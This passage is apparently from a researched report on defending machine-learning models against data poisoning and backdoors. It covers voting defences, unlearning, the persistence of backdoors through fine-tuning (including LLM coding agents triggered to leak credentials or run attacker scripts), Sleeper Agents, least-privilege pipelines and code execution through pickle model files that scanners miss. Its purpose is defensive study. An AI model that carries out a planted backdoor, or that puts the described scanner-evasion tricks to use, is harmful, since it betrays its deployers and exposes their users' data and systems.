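with the brackets meaning that the result is rounded down. Say the software company trains 100 small email sorters this way, and 70 of them call a message dangerous while 30 call it safe. If ties count as dangerous, no attacker could have changed the verdict by planting 20 or fewer emails. If ties count as safe, the limit is 19. Altering an existing email counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so in either case the limit for altered emails is about half as high.

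The guarantee holds whatever the planted emails contain. But it assumes the training and voting software is sound, and it covers only the data the company divided. If all 100 sorters start from the same backdoored model, they may all vote for the label the attacker wants.

This defence reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct label for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added pictures. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence could do better by more than a constant factor if its conjecture is true and the models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

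The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend combining several models, reasoning that poisoned data may affect only some of them. They don't mention training each model on separate data. If the models share training data, they could all learn from the same poisoned examples, and a vote among them would not guarantee protection.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to language models. Plain voting works badly on generated text because changing one word affects every word after it, and because models can split the vote by wording the same answer differently. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate two guarantees, one that an attacker can't change the text at all and one that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. The second is often easier to give.

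The largest test used 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a separate part of a dataset of 50,000 examples of software tool use. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the group's choice of tool. The group chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training and setting up all 500 copies took less than two hours on one GPU, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

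They also ran a real attack on models of up to 4 billion parameters, corrupting 10% of the human preference data. Voting among 20 models cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. That is far more corrupted data than a vote among 20 models can guarantee protection against, so the result is encouraging evidence about one attack but not a proof.

Ghitu and Wicker protect only fine-tuning and preference data. Pretraining data would be much harder to divide among models. To tolerate 250 planted documents, a vote needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant. For now, the method suits narrow tasks such as sorting email better than general language models.

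### Unlearning as a cheaper substitute

Machine unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Much of the research grew out of privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. If unlearning also worked on poisoned data, a model's owner could avoid most of the cost of retraining.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. They made the conditions generous by giving each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training computation. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

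The results depended on the purpose of the poison. One attack lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to between 70% and 82%. Continuing to train on the remaining clean data brought it back to about 87%, close to the 89% of a retrained model, but two of the methods left the classifier guessing at random. Continued training generally failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, even though the model's overall accuracy looked good.

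Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so reversing their effect takes more computation than the budget allowed. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean data barely affects, so further training on clean data doesn't move the weights back.

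The later paper *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on mislabelled and backdoored images, and also found that success varied greatly with the attack and its setting. It again assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned images. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

An owner is likely to find only some of the poisoned data, and in that case unlearning can occasionally do better than retraining. Goel and colleagues tested selective synaptic dampening, which finds weights that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data and shrinks them. With only 10% of the poisoned pictures identified, it removed the backdoor, whereas retraining with the other 90% still in the data produced a new model with the same backdoor. But the method lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about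 nine percentage points, and it failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels. The backdoor seems to have depended on a few unusually important weights, while the label confusion was spread across many. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy in its tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

The original dampening method was one of the eight methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it didn't remove the subtler poison they used on images. Its success against a white pattern in the corner of a picture is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a backdoor in a large language model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as deteriorating rapidly when the owner has identified less than 80% of the poison, but it relies on the earlier studies and adds no new test.

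The research can also help owners find more of the poison before retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a model's misbehaviour on as little as one input back to the training examples responsible. The owner can then remove them and retrain. This requires at least one input that triggers the backdoor, which an owner with only a vague suspicion doesn't have.

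## Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data

The software company in the earlier example can't retrain the university laboratory's model from scratch, because it doesn't have the laboratory's data, but it can continue training the weights it downloaded. It already planned to do this to teach the model to sort email, so if that training also removed a backdoor, the protection would take almost no extra work.

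Further training also takes much less compute than starting again. Hu and colleagues, who poisoned the pretraining data of language models, used about 1,700 GPU-hours to pretrain their model with 4 billion parameters (16 GPUs for four and a half days), and about 100 for all the later training that turned it into an agent. Well-funded companies build on other developers' weights too. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, whose coding model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5.

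Unlike retraining from scratch, though, fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker may have shaped.

### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor alone

If the company fine-tunes the model on 10,000 ordinary emails, none of them will contain the trigger, the odd phrase that makes the model pass dangerous messages as safe. The model never makes that mistake during training, so there is no error to correct. The backdoor can still fade, but only as a side effect of changes to weights it shares with ordinary behaviour.

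Zhan and colleagues estimate this side effect with a standard approximation that involves two losses. A loss measures how far a model is from giving a desired answer. The clean-task loss uses ordinary inputs and correct answers. The backdoor loss, *L*_bd, uses triggered inputs, with the attacker's answer as the desired one, so a low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased.

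One step of fine-tuning moves the weights *θ* a short way against the clean-task gradient, *G*_cl:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here *η* is the step size, or learning rate. If *G*_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, that loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx-\eta\;G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It can have any sign:

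- If it is positive, the backdoor loss falls. Clean training then strengthens the backdoor.
- If it is zero, the backdoor loss barely changes.
- If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens.

Suppose a model has two weights, a backdoor gradient of (0, 2) and a step size of 0.01. If the clean-task gradient is (3, 0), its dot product with the backdoor gradient is zero and the backdoor loss doesn't change, because the clean examples only affect a weight that the backdoor doesn't use. If the clean-task gradient is (3, −1), the dot product is −2 and the backdoor loss rises by 0.02. If it is (3, 1), the dot product is 2 and the loss falls by 0.02.

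The approximation holds for one small step, but both gradients change as training continues. The clean-task gradient also tends to shrink as the model fits its examples, so repeating the same data has less and less effect on the backdoor. The attack success rate does not change in proportion to the backdoor loss, which can rise for some time before the model stops giving the attacker's answer.

### Dormant neurons and safety training

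*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three known backdoor attacks on image and speech models and found that the triggers activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean inputs. A dormant neuron outputs zero, so its weights have no effect on the clean-task loss and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged.

Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the neurons least active on clean data, then fine-tuned the remaining network. The table shows the attack success rate under each treatment.

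| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

The combination lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign result looks worse partly because that attacker only needed the model to make any mistake, rather than a particular one. Fine-tuning took minutes to an hour, while training one of these networks from scratch could take six days.

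They then built an attack that made the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same neurons. Pruning alone no longer worked, but fine-tuning could now change the backdoor's weights, and combining the two cut the success rates to 0%, 0% and 37%. Liu and colleagues tested only one family of networks, and they warned that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning would never remove the backdoor.

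In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared, then gave them standard safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), by Huang, Puri and colleagues, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors deliberately and studied only a few behaviours, so the experiment did not show how often backdoors survive safety training.

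### Simple backdoors and ones built to last

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on whether the attacker prepared for it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a simple backdoor with one they had designed to last. They used three small language models that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the trigger made the models decline to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. This should favour the defender, since users rarely know which task an attacker has targeted.

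| Model | Simple backdoor, at release | After clean fine-tuning | Durable backdoor, at release | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On the two larger models, the simple backdoor nearly disappeared. The durable one was unaffected and still worked at least 99% of the time after another round of fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. A third kind, which Cui and colleagues made by editing weights directly, was weaker but also survived. After clean fine-tuning, its success rate went from 53% to 54% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 53% on the LLaMA model.

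Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients. The clean task's gradient had a similarity of 0.20 to the simple backdoor's and 0.60 to the durable one's, on a scale where 1 means that two gradients point in exactly the same direction. This ranking fits the account above, but because 0.20 is positive, the one-step formula predicts that clean training should have strengthened the simple backdoor. Its success rate instead fell from 100% to 70%. The mismatch may arise because Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the model's final layer of word representations and not across all its weights.

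Developers often mix data from earlier tasks into fine-tuning so that a model keeps its existing skills, but this can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming without any film reviews, the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on reviews also fell, to 81%. When they mixed in clean reviews, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time.

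### Coding agents after two stages of training

Zhan and colleagues tested larger models on a more realistic task. They used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as agents that fix software problems by reading files and running commands. A certain comment in the code made an agent send a file of credentials to an attacker's server.

The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving problems. The attacker had no access to the developer's data, and the two datasets shared no tasks. The researchers measured each attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs, with one attempt per input.

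| Model | Backdoor | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before the developer's supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which removed most of it. But an agent that leaks credentials on 7% of triggered inputs is still dangerous, because an attacker can plant the trigger comment in many files. The strengthened backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before releasing the model, survived SFT much better at every size.

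Reinforcement learning hardly changed any of these figures. With 100 inputs, a difference of a point or two is well within chance. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, two of the rates rose, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, but Zhan and colleagues don't know why or whether the rises would recur. Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoors intact because it changed the models so little. Its peak learning rate was one hundredth of the rate used for SFT, and it ran for one twentieth as many steps. A developer who trains for longer might get a different result.

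Further SFT helped only when the data was new. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they continued training from a copy saved near the end of that run, 800 updates on the same records left the success rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new records lowered it to 2%. This would be expected if the model had little left to learn from the old records and their gradient had become small. However, the new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so being new wasn't the only difference, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model remained useful.

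The percentages also depend on how the researchers divided the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, 40% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the 3-billion-parameter model still worked after SFT. Both models were presumably trained on widely used public data, and an attacker could easily use the same collections as a developer.

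To explain backdoor survival, Zhan and colleagues measured each released model's initial backdoor strength, calculated from the backdoor's loss, and the backdoor's compatibility with clean training. Compatibility is the dot product from the formula divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. They made variants of one model that differed mainly in strength, with compatibility close to zero. After SFT, the backdoor's success rate was 23% in the weakest variants and up to 95% in the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, backdoors with higher compatibility generally survived better.

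Compatibility was negative for the ordinary backdoor and positive for the strengthened one at all three model sizes, so the formula gets the direction of the difference right. But it can't predict the outcome of 3,000 steps, since the strengthened backdoors all lost some effect despite positive compatibility. It also seems to be of little use for comparing different models. The strengthened 30-billion-parameter model had higher measured strength and compatibility than the 7-billion-parameter one, yet its backdoor survived only half as well.

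The original version of the largest of these models solved 101 of 300 problems in a standard programming test, and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 20. A customer who compared the download's score with the published one would have noticed the drop and might have rejected the model before fine-tuning it. The drop came from the way the researchers inserted the backdoor, and a more patient attacker might avoid it.

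### Backdoors that begin in pretraining data

Hu and colleagues inserted their backdoor much earlier, by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, and used clean data in every later stage. The table gives averages over three runs for the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, which makes the agent run an attacker's script. Preference training here means training on pairs of better and worse answers.

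| After this stage | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor much more effective. After pretraining, the model had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which gave the backdoor a way to act. A positive dot product would produce this kind of effect, although Hu and colleagues didn't measure gradients. A company that tests a base model before fine-tuning could therefore underestimate the danger, even if it somehow knew the trigger.

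The figure of 92.7% isn't comparable with Zhan and colleagues' 74% or 76%, which count single tries. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in 32 is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

For *p* = 5%, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is already 81%. Hu and colleagues count 32 tries because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This reasonably measures the risk to a busy service, but 50.9% is the better figure for comparing how well backdoors survive.

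The backdoor survived better in larger models. After all the clean training, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Chance had a large influence on the 1.7-billion-parameter results, which ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. Zhan and colleagues' results for the ordinary backdoor show no such trend, so larger models may not always retain backdoors better.

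The type of trigger mattered even more. When the trigger was a string of rare symbols instead of a file path, the final rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was only 10.5%, or 1.8% on a single try. The amount of poison also mattered. Hu and colleagues trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, and none issued the malicious command after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor, but they measured it before any such fine-tuning.

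Hu and colleagues suggest that their poison in ordinary prose survived clean training because that training can teach an agent how to follow instructions without contradicting what the prose stated as fact. Their imitation conversations reached only 3.2% in 32 tries with the file-path trigger. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### Unlearning a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

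Removing a backdoor is much easier for someone who knows the trigger. They can add the trigger to ordinary inputs, pair these with correct answers and fine-tune the model on the pairs, which trains it directly to ignore the trigger.

The software company doesn't know the trigger, but it could plant a second backdoor of its own, remove that one, and hope that the original disappears too. Huang and colleagues tested this idea on agents built from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each experiment went as follows:

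1. The researchers installed an "original" backdoor. For example, a user's location in a certain city might make the agent transfer money.
2. They installed a "defensive" backdoor with a different trigger and a different action.
3. They fine-tuned the agent to behave normally when the defensive trigger appeared.

They carried out the first two steps for 115 pairs of backdoors. The table shows what happened to the original after the second step.

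| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Original erased | 56 |
| Original trigger still recognised, but without its old action | 19 |
| Original persisted | 15 |
| Original weakened | 10 |
| Defensive backdoor failed to take hold | 15 |

The paper's headline figure of about 56% excludes the 15 failures. A defender can detect these failures, because they know the defensive trigger, and try again. In 8 of the 19 pairs where the agent still recognised the original trigger, that trigger now set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. In the experiments that action was as harmful as the original one, so a real defender should choose a harmless action.

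Huang and colleagues report that the third step removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In 22 of their 40 runs, they taught the agent to ignore the defensive trigger and carry on with its task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21. In the other 18, they taught it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate ended below 5% in 14. The original backdoor therefore remained active in 5 of the 40 runs. The sample also leans towards backdoors that had not fully persisted after the second step, so the procedure may work less often against the most persistent ones.

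An attacker can install several backdoors at once. When models contained two to four backdoors each, the second step erased only 28 of 78 (36%), but the third step still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the original triggers. Unlearning that backdoor also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models.

All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment. For every backdoor, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to write a set phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before acting, so that they could measure whether it had recognised the trigger. A real attacker would leave this out, and the shared habit may have made the backdoors easier to remove together. Survival also depended on details that a defender can't see, such as which language model wrote the training examples.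 When the researchers rebuilt five of the surviving backdoors with examples from a different model, the second step erased four of them.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a similar idea on six models from three families. They gave each model up to eight backdoors, which caused behaviors such as switching to French or writing in capital letters, and removed one at a time. They also included a control that Huang and colleagues' main results lack, which was the same amount of further training on text without triggers. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 84 million tokens of this clean text left the backdoors' success rates unchanged, so the benefit came from unlearning a backdoor and not from training in general.

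Unlearning a backdoor that made the model switch to German also removed one that made it switch to French, but backdoors that made a model write one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor helped remove another when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the second directly. This helps explain the results, but a defender can't make the comparison for an unknown backdoor.

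The effect extended to backdoors planted during pretraining. The developers of the Gaperon models had deliberately put two language-switching backdoors in the pretraining data, and removing either one from the trained models also removed the other. But every trigger in the study consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. The result therefore gives less reason to expect success against triggers like the ordinary file paths used by Hu and colleagues.

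### Why a defender can't confirm success

A company that doesn't know the trigger can only test inputs it thinks of. Zhan and colleagues also tried 100 matching inputs without the trigger, and after reinforcement learning none set off the malicious command. A company running those tests would have counted zero attacks whether the backdoor still worked 7% of the time or 76%.

Searching for the trigger is rarely practical. There are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-word sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Some triggers are easier to guess. Several of Huang and colleagues' backdoors responded to requests in a particular language, which a company could check in an afternoon. But the company would also need to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, and a subtle flaw in code is harder to spot than an unexpected money transfer.

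The gradient formula doesn't help here either. Calculating the backdoor loss or its gradient requires both the trigger and the attacker's intended answer.

More precise removal methods tend to assume that the defender has the missing knowledge about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a defender who starts from a known trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger or has reconstructed it.

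A low attack success rate can still be misleading. Chapagain and colleagues examine gradient ascent, a common method that trains a model to avoid the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. This makes other answers more likely, but not necessarily the correct one. Suppose an email sorter labels messages "safe", "advertising" or "dangerous", and a trigger makes it label dangerous messages "safe". After gradient ascent, the trigger might make it label them "advertising". The original attack's success rate would then be zero, although the trigger still controlled the label. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, and they measure its accuracy on triggered inputs as well as the original attack's success rate. They don't claim that this removes backdoors with other triggers.

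If a company plants a defensive backdoor as a test, its disappearance may not mean that the original has gone too. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' runs of the third step, the defensive backdoor's success rate fell to 2% or less, but the original remained active in 5 of them.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and look for signs of a trigger while it runs. Cui and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It flagged 99% of inputs containing the trigger for their durable backdoor, but also 10% of clean inputs. If the hospital received 1,000 ordinary emails a day, its staff would have about 100 false alarms to check.

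Fine-tuning on fresh, clean data is still worthwhile for a company that has to adapt the model anyway, since it weakened most of the simple backdoors in these experiments. But the company can't tell whether fine-tuning has worked, so it also has to limit what the model could do if a backdoor survived.

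## Least privilege for pipelines, model loading and deployed models

A company that can't rule out a hidden backdoor in its model can still restrict the permissions of the model and of every program that handles it before deployment. An attacker who takes over a program gains that program's permissions. Least privilege doesn't prevent the takeover, but it limits what the attacker can do afterwards.

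### One pipeline as a table of permissions

Suppose the software company from the earlier example moves its email sorter through five programs. A data collector gathers example emails, a training job fine-tunes the model on them, an evaluator tests the result, a release job publishes it, and a serving system runs it for the hospital. None of them needs much:

| Program | May read | May write | May contact |
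|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Approved sources | New files in a quarantine area | The approved sources |
| Training job | The checked dataset, the base model and the training code | New files in its own folder | Internal storage |
| Evaluator | The new model and the test set | A test report | Internal storage |
| Release job | The new model and its test report | New versions in the release registry | The registry and the signing service |
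| Serving system | The released model and incoming emails | A label for each email, and new log entries | The hospital's mail server |

It is quicker to run everything under one account that can read and write all files and reach the whole internet. The next table compares what an attacker who took over each program could do with that shared account and with the narrow permissions.

| Captured program | With the shared account | With narrow permissions |
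|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Edit the checked dataset or the finished weights, then publish them | Add poison to new data, which still has to pass the quarantine checks |
| Training job | Copy all the company's data and publish a malicious model directly | Plant a backdoor in one model, which still has to pass evaluation |
| Evaluator | Replace the model it is testing | Pass a bad model or fail a good one, without altering either |
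| Release job | Rewrite the data, test reports and logs as well as the release | Publish a malicious file to every customer |
| Serving system | Reach back into the pipeline and poison the next version | Read the hospital's emails and mislabel them |

Even with narrow permissions, an attacker who takes over a program can misuse the access it needs for its job. The training job has to write weights, so an attacker who controls it can write backdoored ones. Later hash checks, and an evaluator that doesn't know the trigger, would probably miss the backdoor. But narrow permissions would stop the attacker from editing the test report or the original dataset, which the company would need to repair the model.

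The evaluator needs tight limits because it often opens models that nobody has checked yet. If one of them contains malicious code, the code runs with the evaluator's permissions.

Release rights are the most valuable rights in the pipeline to an attacker. Someone who can publish reaches every customer at once, without needing poisoned data to survive filtering, training and evaluation. If the release job can also obtain the company's signature for any file, the attacker's file will pass the customers' own checks.

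### Dividing the power to release

Separation of duties means that no single person or program can complete a sensitive action alone. The company could apply it to releases as follows:

1. The training job records the hash of the model it produced.
2. The evaluator records a pass for that exact hash.
3. A member of staff who didn't start the training run approves the release.
4. The signing service checks all three records and signs only the model with that hash.

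An attacker who takes over the release job then can't get a signature for a new malicious file. They might still republish an older approved version with a known flaw, so customers' software should block downgrades that lack separate approval. The arrangement also fails if one administrator controls all the accounts, because an attacker needs only that administrator's password.

The NCSC recommends two-person controls, where necessary, for protecting data and models. When an organisation can't vet its labellers, the NCSC also suggests splitting the dataset into segments so that no labeller can edit much of it. This limits general vandalism but may not stop a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to backdoor a fine-tuned model, and a dishonest labeller who could edit 1% of a 10,000-email dataset could poison 100. The NCSC also suggests giving each item to several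 labellers and flagging any disagreement. That would catch a lone dishonest labeller more reliably, but the organisation would have to pay for every label more than once.

The programs also need credentials, such as passwords or tokens, to prove what they are allowed to do. A copied password works until somebody changes it, while a short-lived token expires on its own and can be limited to one program and to specific actions and files. For example, the training job's token might let it read version 12 of the dataset and write to one folder for the next six hours.

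That token would be useless to anyone who found it in an old log a week later, but an attacker inside the running job could use it and request new ones while they controlled the job. Copying a dataset or publishing a release may take only minutes, so a short lifetime doesn't make up for broad permissions. Stolen release tokens were also involved in the 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models.

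Microsoft's AI researchers made this kind of mistake when they published a link on GitHub to share image recognition models. The link contained a storage token, and in 2023 the security firm Wiz found that the token opened the entire storage account instead of one folder. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. The token, which was valid until 2051, also gave full control instead of read-only access, so a stranger could have altered the shared models before other people downloaded them.

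Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed. A read-only token for the one folder would have served the researchers' purpose and kept the other files out of reach, though it is unclear how much an attacker would have taken.

### How loading a model can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. As *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Most instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists. One kind imports a Python function by name, and another calls the function with arguments from the stack and puts the result back on the stack.

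A legitimate model file might use these instructions to call a function that turns stored bytes into an array of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands. Python calls that function while rebuilding the model, with all the permissions of the person or program loading the file.

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, those with at least 1,000 downloads a month, contained pickle files in March 2025. Some of these repositories also offered the same model in a safer format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. The difference doesn't measure a fall over time, because the earlier study included repositories of any age. New models may well use pickle less often, but people still download the old ones, and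 the new pickle files include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Loading a model can also run code through custom loading scripts. If a model has an unusual design, the standard software may not be able to assemble it, so its author includes Python files that do. The user has to allow these files to run with a setting such as `trust_remote_code=True`, and the software then downloads them and runs them with the user's permissions.

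Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted the repositories with such code on five platforms:

| Platform | With custom loading code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

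The total of 46,097 may be somewhat too high, because on most platforms a repository could qualify by containing a file with one of several typical names, whether or not the model needed that file.

Siddiq and colleagues then searched the code for weaknesses. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and 31.9% of those on OpenCSG, but most of its warnings concerned a minor habit in how programmers check for errors. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% on Hugging Face, most often for loading data unsafely. A search for known malware mainly matched harmless things, such as a file format for 3D graphics. The study shows how many models request the user's full permissions and that some of their code is carelessly written, but not how many are malicious.

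As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms that scanned uploads automatically, while OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. No platform fully sandboxed custom loading code. In online discussions, many developers wrongly believed that the setting only let the software read a model's description.

A company that needs such a model should read the code and pin the exact version it read.

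### Safe formats and loading flags

The simplest protection is a file format that can't contain instructions. A Safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so a program that reads it has nothing to execute. Some software still has to define how the numbers fit together. A company that uses a well-known library for this needs to trust only that library, but using a custom script from the model's author brings back the original risk of running untrusted code.

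When publishers convert a model to Safetensors, they often leave the pickle version in the same repository for older software. A company should therefore specify which file to load, or delete the pickle copy from its own storage.

Safe loading flags are the next option for a model that comes only as a pickle. PyTorch, the most common framework for these files, has a `weights_only` setting, on by default since version 2.6, that lets the file call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the default list would block. Some libraries avoid this problem by turning the setting off themselves. Flair, a text analysis library, does so in its own loading function, so users may never learn that the protection is off.

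PickleBall is designed to block fewer harmless models. It reads a library's source code, identifies the functions that library's models legitimately need, and allows only those. Generating these rules took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine the permitted functions.

Some security settings for loading models protect less than their names suggest. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six new flaws in Keras, a deep learning framework, and Skops, a library for sharing models. Each let a model run arbitrary code, and several did so despite settings or checks meant to prevent it. In one case, Keras silently ignored its "safe mode" for files in an older format. The developers have fixed all six flaws, but Google's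 security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary.

The name "safe mode" seems to reassure people anyway. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners two Keras scripts that differed only in this setting. 44 of them worried that the model might run arbitrary code when safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on.

### What scanners miss

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious contents. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) calls scanners the most widely deployed protection for pickle models, and Hugging Face uses several. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models:

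| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for certain actions | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | Allows only functions on a fixed list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows only functions the model's library needs | 0 | 51 |

The scanners missed attacks because they looked for known dangers. Five of the models that got past ModelScan used harmful functions missing from its list, and three fetched the harmful part from elsewhere during loading. The restricted loaders stopped every attack but also rejected many harmless models, and a user who needs one of those models will be tempted to switch the protection off.

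Qin and colleagues found another gap. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. An attacker can make the file change the table first, so that a harmless-looking number leads to a dangerous function. ModelScan examined two such files and reported neither. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged both, but only because they accessed the table. It hadn't worked out what they would run. Neither tool could scan seven other malicious files, which an earlier study had packaged so that scanners would overlook their contents.

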